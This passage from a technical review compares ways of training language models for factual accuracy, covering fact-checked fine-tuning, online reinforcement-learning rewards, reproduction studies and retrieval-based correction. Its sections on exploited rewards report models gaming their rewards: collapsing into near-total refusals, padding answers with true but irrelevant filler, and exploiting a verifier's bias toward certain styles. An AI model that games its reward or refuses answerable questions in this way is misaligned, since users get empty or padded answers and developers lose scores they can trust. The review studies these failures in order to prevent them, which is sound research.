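| Qwen, UNIT-cut | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
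| Qwen, Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Qwen, Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| OLMo, standard SFT | 6 | 7,830 | 77.9% | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% |
| OLMo, Recall Rewrite | 40 | 6,730 | 82.7% | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |

Training on the model's own unfiltered samples did no better than training on human answers, and these percentages were slightly lower. Filtering the samples helped, since Evidence Rewrite scored 7 points higher than FLAME on WildHalu and 8 points higher on biographies. Part of this gain came from expanding each sample before filtering. Without that step, the gains over FLAME were 6 points on WildHalu and 4 on biographies, and the model stated a third fewer supported claims about people.

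Some of the remaining gain may come from the rewriter, because gpt-4o-mini wrote the filtered answers, while FLAME's samples went into training unchanged. The same model also judged claims in both the filter and the test. The two biography pipelines both used Wikipedia, but the WildHalu test used Google results, so shared documents can't explain the gain there.

UNIT-cut did slightly better than Evidence Rewrite, although it never used the model's own samples. On WildHalu it removed about a quarter of the false claims without reducing the number of supported ones. In this experiment, filtering mattered more than whether a human or the model had written the answers.

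Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but its advantage on biographies depended on refusals. On biographies, the version that Becker and colleagues trained with fewer refusals had a share of 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's, and produced 2,989 supported claims compared with UNIT-cut's 5,043. On WildHalu, this version still had a higher share than UNIT-cut (82.8% versus 81.2%).

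On OLMo, Recall Rewrite removed over half of the false claims about people and 30% of the supported ones. This repeats the trade-off seen on Qwen, with fewer refusals. On WildHalu, the OLMo model trained this way was more accurate than the finished OLMo 3 Instruct model (82.7% against 78.5%), which had also gone through DPO and reinforcement learning. On biographies, the finished model was more accurate (51.8% against 47.3%), but it declined to write 229 of the 500.

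Refusing more often has some value when a question has no answer. UnknownBench mixes ordinary questions with ones that contain false premises or invented concepts. Recall Rewrite refused 64–79% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the subtask, compared with 44–57% for standard SFT, but it also refused more questions that it should have answered.

Training on a much larger ordinary SFT dataset was not a substitute for filtering. Qwen trained on one such dataset, Tülu 3, scored 79.1% on WildHalu and 34.4% on biographies. Filtering did little harm to other abilities, as all the Open Assistant models averaged within about 2 points of each other across four benchmarks of coding, math, instruction following and truthfulness.

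### FLAME: a smaller gain in factuality and a loss of helpfulness

Becker and colleagues tested only FLAME's SFT data. The full method follows SFT with DPO on two kinds of preference pairs. The SFT model scores several responses to every instruction for how well they follow it, and these scores determine the first kind of pair. Fact-seeking instructions also get a second pair, in which the response with the highest factual precision is preferred to the one with the lowest. To keep training for accuracy from reducing helpfulness, Lin and colleagues drop the second pair if its two responses differ by more than 0.5 in their instruction-following scores.

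Amatya and colleagues reran the method at its original size, on Llama 2 70B, and also trained a standard version that uses human answers and only the first kind of pair. All win rates are against the standard model after DPO. They come from AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares two responses to the same instruction.

| Llama 2 70B | Biography FActScore, published | Biography FActScore, rebuilt | Win rate, published | Win rate, rebuilt |
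|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 53.9 | 27.1% | 26.1% |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5 | 54.6 | 29.1% | 19.3% |
| FLAME's SFT and DPO | 47.9 | 54.2 | 51.2% | 37.7% |

All four rebuilt models scored 5–9 points higher on biographies than the originals, so models are best compared within each study. On biographies, FLAME beat standard training by 5.6 points in the original study and 2.6 in the reproduction. On factual instructions from AlpacaEval, the gap shrank from 7.1 points to 2.5. On FAVA, the original study reported a gain of 6.0 points, while the reproduction found a loss of 0.6.

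Amatya and colleagues count the factuality result as reproduced, but they reproduced only its direction, not its size. The gain is also measured against standard training, which made the model less accurate. In both studies, ordinary DPO lowered the biography score by more than 2 points, and FLAME avoided most of that loss. In the reproduction, the FLAME model scored only 0.3 points higher than the model with standard SFT alone. In the original experiments, the pretrained Llama 2 70B scored 53.1 when shown five example biographies. That was better than any of the four finetuned models, though the pretrained model wrote fewer supported claims.

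The evidence for FLAME's SFT stage is especially weak. Replacing human answers with the model's own samples added 4.8 points in the original study and 0.7 in the reproduction, and it did not help Qwen.

Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness. Their rebuilt model had a win rate of 37.7%, compared with the original's 51.2%. They had to substitute other reward models because the originals were unavailable, and they used a newer judge for AlpacaEval. But the reward models are not used until DPO, and the rebuilt model was already behind after SFT, with a win rate of 19.3% to the standard model's 26.1%. Other differences must have contributed, such as the judge or the SFT data. The rebuilt FLAME set left out the examples of evaluating responses that the original included.

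### FactAlign: the released model improves, the retrained one does not

Huang and Chen reported that FactAlign raised F1@100 from 61.7% to 86.5% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, from 66.9% to 82.3% for Phi3-Mini and from 80.0% to 87.3% for Llama 3 8B.

When Amatya and colleagues retested the released Llama 3 model, it scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting model. Its responses contained 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones, and precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%. The published increase was similar, from 71.9% to 78.5%. The F1@100 gains are harder to compare because the responses contained about 46 claims in the new test and more than 120 in the original.

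After three rounds of retraining, however, Gemma's F1@100 had fallen from 42.8% to 40.1%, with a 95% confidence interval for the loss of 0.9 to 4.5 points. The responses became shorter and less repetitive but contained more claims per sentence, and unsupported claims increased faster than supported ones.

The retraining did not test the complete FactAlign recipe, because it left out the general preference data. Huang and Chen's own model had also failed to improve without that data, so the retraining result is weaker evidence against FactAlign than it seems.

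Part of the published gain came from the general data. Training on it alone, without any factuality labels, raised F1@100 to 68.9%, compared with 77.1% after one round of training on both kinds of data. On topics outside the factuality training set, training on the general data alone gave 68.2%, and adding the factuality data raised this by about 4 points, to 72.2%.

### The three reinforcement-learning methods

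The other three methods in the study use online reinforcement learning. FactGRPO is the study's name for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which rewards long answers for their supported claims. KnowRL and FAITH train on short questions. The table gives scores before and after training, except for FAITH, where it gives the average gain over four datasets.

| Method and measure | Published | Rebuilt or retested |
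|---|---|---|
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO, precision on factual instructions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| KnowRL's released model, SimpleQA accuracy on attempted questions | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
| FAITH without its final correction stage, precision | +1.20 points | +0.33 points |

Only KnowRL's score matched or exceeded the published gain, and that gain came from refusals. The FactGRPO run used about a tenth of the original training steps, so it is weak evidence of what full training would achieve. It also produced fewer supported claims per response, whereas the original produced more.

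### One benchmark for all five methods

The original papers used different models, test sets, judges and metrics, so their gains can't be ranked. Amatya and colleagues therefore also used each of the five methods to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's finished chat model, and tested the results under the same conditions. "Untrained" below means this chat model without any of the five methods. For the biographies and factual instructions, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the untrained model after correction for multiple comparisons.

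| Method | Biographies: claims per response | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | Biographies: F1@20, relevant claims only | Factual instructions: precision | TruthfulQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 | 62.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 | 59.8% | 43.5% |
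| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1%* | 0.291* | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342* | 62.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036* | 10.1%* | 17.0% |

FLAME and FactAlign, the two methods that train on a fixed set of scored responses, stayed within about 2 points of the untrained model in every percentage column. FLAME's DPO stage raised precision on biographies only slightly, from 33.4% after SFT to 33.8%. FactGRPO lost 18 points on TruthfulQA, and FAITH lost 25.

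Only a few comparisons significantly favored a trained model. When Amatya and colleagues counted only relevant claims as supported, FAITH's precision on biographies was 37.2%, compared with 28.3% for the untrained model. But FAITH's biographies were only a few words long, so this is not a meaningful improvement. FactGRPO's F1@20 on relevant claims rose from 0.325 to 0.342, but the gain was no longer significant at $K = 23$. FactGRPO also had significantly higher precision when the only evidence was the subject's Wikipedia article, which omits many true claims.

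### How much the common benchmark rules out

The test used 490 biographies, enough for even FactGRPO's small improvement in F1@20 to be statistically significant, so it would clearly have detected an increase in precision like FenCE's 14 points. The main doubts are about how closely the trained models matched the original methods.

All five were trained with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. FLAME and FactGRPO originally updated all the weights. FactGRPO again had only a tenth of its original training steps. Each method had only one training run, so the study can't separate a method's effect from variation between runs.

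Amatya and colleagues' version of FLAME also omitted the method's central feature, training a model on its own responses. To save work, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the SFT data from their 70B experiment, which consisted of human answers and samples from Llama 2 70B. In Gu and colleagues' Mask-DPO experiments, training on another model's responses gave a much smaller gain than training on the model's own, so FLAME's result here is weak evidence about training on self-generated text.

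The choice of starting model matters too. Lin and colleagues designed FLAME to replace standard finetuning of a pretrained model, and most of its benefit came from avoiding the errors that standard finetuning adds. A finished chat model has already been through standard finetuning. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also already declined 81% of SimpleQA questions, which left less room to improve by learning when not to answer. But starting from a finished chat model can't explain the lack of gains in general, since FenCE and FactAlign's released model both started from one and improved on it.

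The study did not include FenCE, and none of its five methods corrects or removes false claims in its training responses, so it doesn't test the revision step. Becker and colleagues' results for Evidence Rewrite and UNIT-cut support removing claims before SFT, but neither method corrects claims or uses DPO. The common benchmark does weaken the case for assuming that FenCE's gains would carry over to general use. FenCE used 400 biography prompts for training and 100 more for testing, whereas the five methods used other kinds of training prompts and had to improve on four different tests.

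### Author replies and other evidence of replication

Amatya and colleagues contacted all five papers' authors about differences between the papers and the released code or data. Only FAITH's authors had replied when the study appeared. They supplied missing training data for the correction stage and confirmed that they had lost its Llama 3 configuration. FLAME's lower win rate and the other discrepancies remain unexplained.

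Further evidence comes from papers that rerun an older method as a baseline for a new one, as several have done with FactTune. FactTune originally raised the precision of Llama 2 7B's biographies by 19.4 points. Xie and colleagues found gains of 8.0 points on Llama 2 and 7.5 on Llama 3, and Gu and colleagues found 7.7. In FLAME's pilot study, Lin and colleagues used much the same method and gained 2.5 points over the pretrained model.

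These reruns changed the samples, critics and test prompts, so they aren't exact replications. Every group found an improvement, but the gains were less than half as large as the original one. The groups were trying to beat the method, so they had little reason to tune it carefully, which may have made its gains smaller. Their positive results are also more credible for the same reason.

EVER did worse as a baseline than in its original experiment, possibly because that experiment trained and tested on the same people. FenCE's split avoids this overlap, and its training and test names are public, so another group could repeat the main experiment on the same prompts with a judge that wasn't used in training.

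## How the method compares with online reinforcement learning

FenCE collects the critic's verdicts once, before training begins, while online reinforcement learning runs the critic throughout training. At every online step, the current model writes new responses, the critic scores them, and the scores are used to update the model. Both approaches can use the same critic, but they differ in how much computation they need and in how easily a model can learn to raise its scores from the critic without becoming more accurate.

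### What changes when the verdict becomes a live reward

Online training usually aims to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. DPO has the same objective but trains on a fixed set of pairs.

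Most of the methods below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes an advantage for each response from its reward $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

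Online reinforcement learning samples new responses throughout training, so its data reflects the model's current errors. FenCE's pairs contain the errors the generator made at the start, and halfway through training it may be making different ones. However, an online method reinforces only what the model itself writes, so it has no equivalent of FenCE's corrected biographies.

The critic also has to be fast. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per response, which *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reduced to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel. The paper's online run sampled four responses to each of about 4,000 prompts. Checking them one after another would have taken 22 days at the original speed and 22 hours at the new one. The verifier used 32 H100 GPUs, and training and sampling used another 40. The paper's DPO run trained on 16 GPUs, although it needed more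 verdicts because it checked ten responses per prompt to build the pairs. The online run needed more GPUs mostly because it sampled, checked and trained at the same time.

The most serious change is that online training amplifies the critic's errors. In a fixed dataset, a blind spot in the critic affects a fixed number of examples, but in online training, a response that benefits from the blind spot earns a high reward, so similar responses become more common in later batches. In an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, for example, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

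### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, has three terms meant to prevent this:

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+S) + \mu R$$

$S$ is again the number of supported claims, and $T$ is the total number of claims. $R$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

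The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero and slightly favors longer answers. A single true claim scores 0.50, and ten true claims score 0.91. For the Wollstonecraft biography, with seven supported claims out of ten, the first term is 0.64. An extra claim raises the expected value of this term only if its chance of being supported is above 64%. The threshold under F1@20 is 23% for the same biography, so this reward discourages guessing much more strongly than F1@20 does. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 lowers the threshold to about 56%.

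The table gives averages over six benchmarks that call for long answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
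| Online, precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Online, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Online, all three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Online, all three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision, which was trained for precision and detail, also had the lowest win rate. It inflated its precision and its count of supported claims with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The paper's main model was therefore trained for precision and relevance, with the detail weight set to zero. On biographies, this model raised precision from 25.9% to 47.1% and supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8.

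DPO came close to the main model on precision, with 46.6% on biographies and nearly the same average over all six benchmarks, but its win rate for helpfulness was 16.6 points lower. The DPO pairs were not selected for relevance, so the fairer comparison is with the online run that rewarded only precision. That run beat DPO by about 2 points of precision, 4 supported claims and 6 points of win rate. The relevance term added the other 11 points of win rate, but a developer could also select DPO pairs for relevance.

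The models that checked claims and judged helpfulness during training were different from those used in testing. But VeriScore's procedure supplied both the reward and the test score, and no humans checked the results.

### Rewarding only responses without a detected error

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward, the binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole response against eight passages in a single call. The pipeline downloads up to ten web pages for each prompt before training, so it needs no live searches. Skipping claim extraction made training two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

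They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and with several alternatives:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Long answers: unsupported claims | Short questions: wrong answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| SFT on the most factual response | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Online, share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Online, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

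On biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so the claims the model dropped were mostly errors.

The comparison makes the binary reward look somewhat better than it is. The competing online reward had no relevance term, and the ablation above suggests that this explains much of its loss on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues also stopped training when a model lost more than 10% on any of the general ability tests they report, which helps limit the losses they measure.

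The reward favors brief or vague answers because each risky claim lowers the expected reward. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting a document, a response with 20 claims earns the reward 36% of the time, and one with 10 claims earns it 60% of the time. Only the penalty for moving away from the reference model counters this. In one experiment, the model gave very short, uninformative answers when the penalty's weight, $\beta$, was 0.001, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. The right value seems to depend on the model, because Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B in their main runs.

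The verifier ignores claims that the documents don't mention, so the reward doesn't directly discourage made-up details. The share of unsupported claims still fell, probably because the model became more cautious in general.

Chen and colleagues also tried a 0–10 rating from the same verifier, and a binary version of VeriScore that required at least half the claims to have support. Models exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles, and the quality of their answers dropped. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) takes the opposite position on binary rewards, arguing that they make training updates too variable. It adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to the reward for a correct answer.

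### When refusing earns more than answering

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains reasoning models on short questions with reference answers. A correct answer scores +2, a refusal +1 and a wrong answer −1. The model also gains or loses a point for its format, and gains up to one point for the share of facts in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports.

If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected reward of

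$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

Refusing earns 1, so answering earns more on average only if $3p-1>1$, or $p>2/3$. The other reward terms can shift this threshold. For example, it falls to $1/2$ if the reasoning behind an answer earns half a point more for its facts than the reasoning behind a refusal.

More generally, if a right answer earns $a$, a refusal $b$ and a wrong answer $c$, answering is better when

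$$p > \frac{b-c}{a-c}$$

| Reward | Right | Refusal | Wrong | Answering is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL | +2 | +1 | −1 | 67% |
| KnowRL, refusals penalized | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Correct answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

When Ren and colleagues tested the penalized version, the model at first refused more often, then learned to guess. By the end of training, it answered 78.7% of 300 SimpleQA questions wrong, compared with 57.7% for the standard version.

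That standard version, built on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, gave wrong answers to 78.0% of the questions before training. Its refusal rate rose from 20.3% to 40.7% with training. It answered five of the 300 questions correctly both before and after, so the whole improvement came from refusing questions it would have got wrong.

The fact-checking term contributed little to this result. Without it, the model gave 60.7% wrong answers on SimpleQA and 41.0% on a Chinese version of the test, where the full method gave 58.3%. FactTune, which was trained offline, gave 59.7% wrong answers on SimpleQA but did worse than KnowRL on the Chinese version.

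The binary reward never scores answering above refusing, yet the trained model did not refuse everything. On PopQA, a set of short questions about entities of varying fame, the published rates imply that wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, refusals rose from about 8% to 55%, and correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. Correct answers and refusals earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor replacing one with the other. If the model always answers a question correctly, all its samples earn 1 and the advantages are zero. The model also had not lost knowledge, since it was correct 20.6% of the time when it had to answer, compared with 20.2% before training.

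### Rubric rewards

The rewards so far count claims or detect errors, but none specifies what an answer should contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, address this by giving each prompt a rubric, a checklist of required and optional points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write one, and a third model merges them. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional points, its coverage score is

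$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if a required point is missing} \\[2mm] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The required points for Wollstonecraft might be her profession, her dates, the *Vindication* and her marriage. A biography that omits the *Vindication* scores 0.6 no matter how many minor details it includes.

The combined reward is $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R$. $G$ is 1 if the judge finds support for every factual sentence and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is again a preference over the untrained model's answer. Because the reward is a sum, an answer with one error still earns credit for its coverage, $C$.

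The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The first three columns average four benchmarks, two of which supply documents to the model.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
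| Support and rubric | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

Rewarding only support doubled the share of fully supported answers but made the model leave out more of what the questions asked for. Rewarding only the rubric had the opposite effect. The combined reward improved every column over the untrained model but increased support only modestly. It also improved support and coverage for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama. With the support-only reward, that model's answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones.

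These gains are little evidence of better recall from memory. When the Qwen models wrote biographies without documents, at most 1% of any model's answers were fully supported after training, whatever the reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what the models know. The measure is also very strict for a biography with 15 or more claims, because a single error makes the whole answer count as unsupported.

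### Calibration-aware generation

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared two of these online rewards with a supervised method that closely resembles training on fact-checked responses. In calibration-aware generation, a reasoning model learns to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable before it answers. Luo and colleagues build the training data as follows:

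1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against search results.
3. A step gets the label "reliable" if its share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or weakening whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new.
5. The model trains on the labeled reasoning and the rewritten answer.

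Unlike FenCE, this method leaves doubtful claims in the reasoning and removes them only from the answer. In 1,000 sampled examples, rewriting raised the answers' average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing new.

The table shows F1@K, averaged over five benchmarks of long answers:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
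| None | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Online, binary reward | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Calibration-aware, supervised | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |

The supervised method outscored online reinforcement learning with either reward on all four models, usually by 3 to 5 points. It also shortened the Qwen models' answers by about 60%.

But these online baselines look weak. Chen and colleagues' claim counts for Qwen3-8B's biographies imply that the binary reward raised F1@20 from about 35% to 51%. When Luo and colleagues reran this training, the same model's F1@K on biographies rose only from 39.9% to 40.1%. Different values of $K$ can't explain the missing gain. Either the rerun trained the model less effectively, or the original gain depended on Chen and colleagues' prompts and settings. The supervised method may also have had an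 advantage because GPT-5 both rewrote its training answers and checked claims in the test.

Luo and colleagues also trained models online without a live critic. The smaller model writes new responses, and a larger model that has already learned the method provides the target probabilities for every token. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 69.1 to 70.6 and Qwen3-4B's from 63.2 to 66.1.

### Exploited rewards in the reproduction study

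Amatya and colleagues reported three ways models earned reward without becoming more factual, but their results for each training stage suggest that reinforcement learning directly caused only one.

The clearest case is KnowRL, where the model refused 97–100% of questions by the last fifth of training in four of the first runs. These runs used the released code's learning rate (ten times the paper's), skipped the initial supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, or did both. With the SFT stage and the paper's learning rate, the refusal rate stayed near 0.2% for all 150 steps.

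This stable run does not show that the reward is safe. The run's average reward was still about −0.64, while a model that refused everything would have earned at least +1 from the answer term. SFT had lowered the refusal rate from 22.7% to 3.7%, so the model sampled few refusals for training to reinforce. With longer training, it might still have learned to refuse. The released KnowRL model refused 93% of the SimpleQA questions in the same study, which suggests that this can happen.

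FAITH produced one-word answers. Its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 during SFT on short reference answers, before reinforcement learning began, and stayed at that length afterward. The reinforcement learning stage uses rewards from −2 to +2 that depend on whether the model seems to know the answer. Its reward model accepts any answer that the reference answer contains, so it can credit incomplete answers.

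Filler claims, which are true but irrelevant, raised FactGRPO's reward. The other methods' long biographies contained filler at least as often, and FactGRPO's average reward hardly rose during training, so the model probably wrote filler before training could have reinforced it. The original paper's ablation is better evidence of reward exploitation, because in it the win rate fell as the reward for detail went up.

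### Whether online training works better

Amatya and colleagues concluded that online and offline training performed similarly. Neither group improved on the untrained model in the common benchmark, apart from a few small or misleading gains. The stage after SFT changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1@K on long answers by less than 3 points. The two largest losses, both on TruthfulQA, came from SFT. The untrained model's accuracy was 41.6%. FactGRPO's was 23.6% after SFT and 23.1% after reinforcement learning, and FAITH's was 16.5% and 17.0%.

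These results don't establish that the two approaches are equally good when fully trained. The FactGRPO run had only a tenth of the original training steps. Its average reward barely rose, from 0.70 in the first 80 steps to 0.70, 0.69, 0.74 and 0.72 in successive blocks of 80, so the model was unlikely to improve on a benchmark.

The original studies trained for longer and found online methods better, but by very different margins. DPO nearly matched FactGRPO on precision, while in Chen and colleagues' experiments it reduced unsupported claims about a third as much as the binary reward did. Both groups were comparing DPO with their own method, and neither included revised responses in its preference pairs. Revision added 4.5 points to FenCE's precision, so offline training can probably do better than these baselines suggest. No published experiment compares FenCE with an online method.

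### Choosing between the two approaches

| | Training on fact-checked responses | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | FenCE needs about 140,000 critic calls, all before training. Several runs can share the data. | FactGRPO checks about 16,000 responses and the binary reward about 256,000. Every new run needs new verdicts. |
| Stability | The data stay fixed, and a developer can read them before training. | Results depend heavily on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the starting model. |
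| Coverage | Revision can keep a response's true claims, and pair selection can control for length. | The model says less unless the reward or $\beta$ prevents it. |
| Critic errors | Wrong verdicts affect a fixed set of examples, but wrong corrections can add false claims. | The model can discover and repeat whatever the critic overrates. |

The call counts are not directly comparable, because one FenCE call judges a single claim and one call for the binary reward judges a whole response. The figure of 256,000 is based on Chen and colleagues' typical run of 2,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. Some online methods also move work out of the training loop. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, prepares a factual checklist for each prompt in advance.

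For long answers from memory, training on fact-checked responses is a better starting point than online reinforcement learning. It needs less hardware at any one time, and a developer can audit the critic's verdicts before they affect the model. The audit matters most when the critic rejects many true claims, as VeriScore did in the human audit.

Online training is a stronger choice for short questions with reference answers. A judge can compare each answer with the reference, and the developer can set how confident the model should be before it answers by adjusting the rewards for right, wrong and declined answers. Online training may also suit long answers if the developer has a fast verifier and a reward that covers relevance. In that case, the developer should track supported claims, refusals and a second judge's scores throughout training, and stop when the reward rises but the second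 judge's scores do not.

A developer can also use both methods, since FactGRPO and KnowRL already begin with supervised finetuning. Finetuning on fact-checked responses could replace that stage, and a short online run could then correct the remaining errors. No one has yet tested this combination with FenCE's data.

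## How the method compares with retrieval and with correction at answer time

FenCE's pipeline searches for documents only while it builds the training data, and the finished generator answers from memory. A developer could instead give the model documents while it writes, or have a checker revise each answer before the user sees it. Both alternatives can supply facts that the model never learned, but they add work to every answer.

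### Three uses of documents

In retrieval-augmented answering, the system searches with the user's question and adds the best passages to the prompt, and the model answers from those passages and what it learned in training. In many current products, the model instead writes the search queries and chooses which pages to open.

Correction at answer time starts from a finished draft. RARR, by Gao and colleagues, generates questions about the draft, searches for the answers, and edits the sentences that conflict with what it finds. FAVA, by Mishra and colleagues (2024), trains a separate model to do the editing. This model reads the draft alongside retrieved passages, labels each error by type, and proposes a replacement.

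Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 method from Meta, has the model check its own answer without retrieving documents. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that could expose errors in it, answers those questions without access to the draft, and then revises the draft. Like repeated sampling, this can expose guesses, but it can't expose a false claim that the model makes consistently.

*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes FINCH-ZK, a system that checks a response against other models' answers instead of documents. It sends reworded versions of the prompt to several models, and a judge model compares every sentence of the draft with each of their answers. An "improver" model then rewrites the doubtful sentences and revises the whole response. In one example, a biography of the computer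 scientist Leslie Lamport said his doctorate was from Berkeley, and the comparison led to the correct university, Brandeis. The system does not catch errors that all the models share.

| | Training on fact-checked responses | Retrieval while answering | Correction afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added latency | None | Searching and reading | Checking and rewriting, once the draft is complete |
| Added cost | Almost all before deployment | Searches and longer prompts | Several model calls per answer, sometimes one or more per claim |
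| Freshness | Limited by the pretraining data | As current as the search results | As current as the checker's documents, if it uses any |
| Facts the model never learned | It should omit them or decline | It can state them if the search finds them | It can fix claims in the draft but may not add what is missing |

Up-to-date information matters most where facts change on a schedule. Masimov and colleagues chose to study European cardiology guidelines partly because they are revised every few years, which leaves a model's memory out of date. With retrieval, a hospital can replace the old guideline with the new one. Training the model on its own responses would at best teach it to stop stating the old thresholds.

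### FenCE's reasons for leaving retrieval out

Xie and colleagues call a comparison with retrieval unfair because retrieval needs outside sources at answer time, while their generator receives only a request for a biography. They add that most retrieval methods aim to help a model understand long passages, whereas their own method aims to help it make better use of what it saw in pretraining.

These are good reasons to keep retrieval out of an experiment on recall, but they don't help a developer who has to choose between training and retrieval. FenCE already requires setting up retrieval, because its critic uses three search tools. Giving the untrained generator the same tools for the 100 test biographies would have been a small addition and would have shown how much of retrieval's benefit the training captures.

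Xie and colleagues have a different reason for leaving out methods that work at answer time. These methods call the model several times, which causes a delay that Xie and colleagues consider unacceptable in production. Goel and colleagues measured that delay for Claude Sonnet 4 on 198 graduate-level science questions. For the results in the table, a judge model with access to reference explanations decided whether each full response was correct.

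| Setup | Seconds per answer | Cost per answer | Right choice | Full response correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.1 | $0.010 | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Extended thinking, no correction | 36.6 | $0.017 | 72.2% | 65.7% |
| FINCH-ZK, 3 samples | 35.8 | $0.154 | 69.7% | 54.0% |
| FINCH-ZK, 10 samples | 37.9 | $0.388 | 75.8% | 59.1% |

Latency has become a weaker argument against correction at answer time since 2024. Correction took about as long as extended thinking, and people who use reasoning models already accept that wait.

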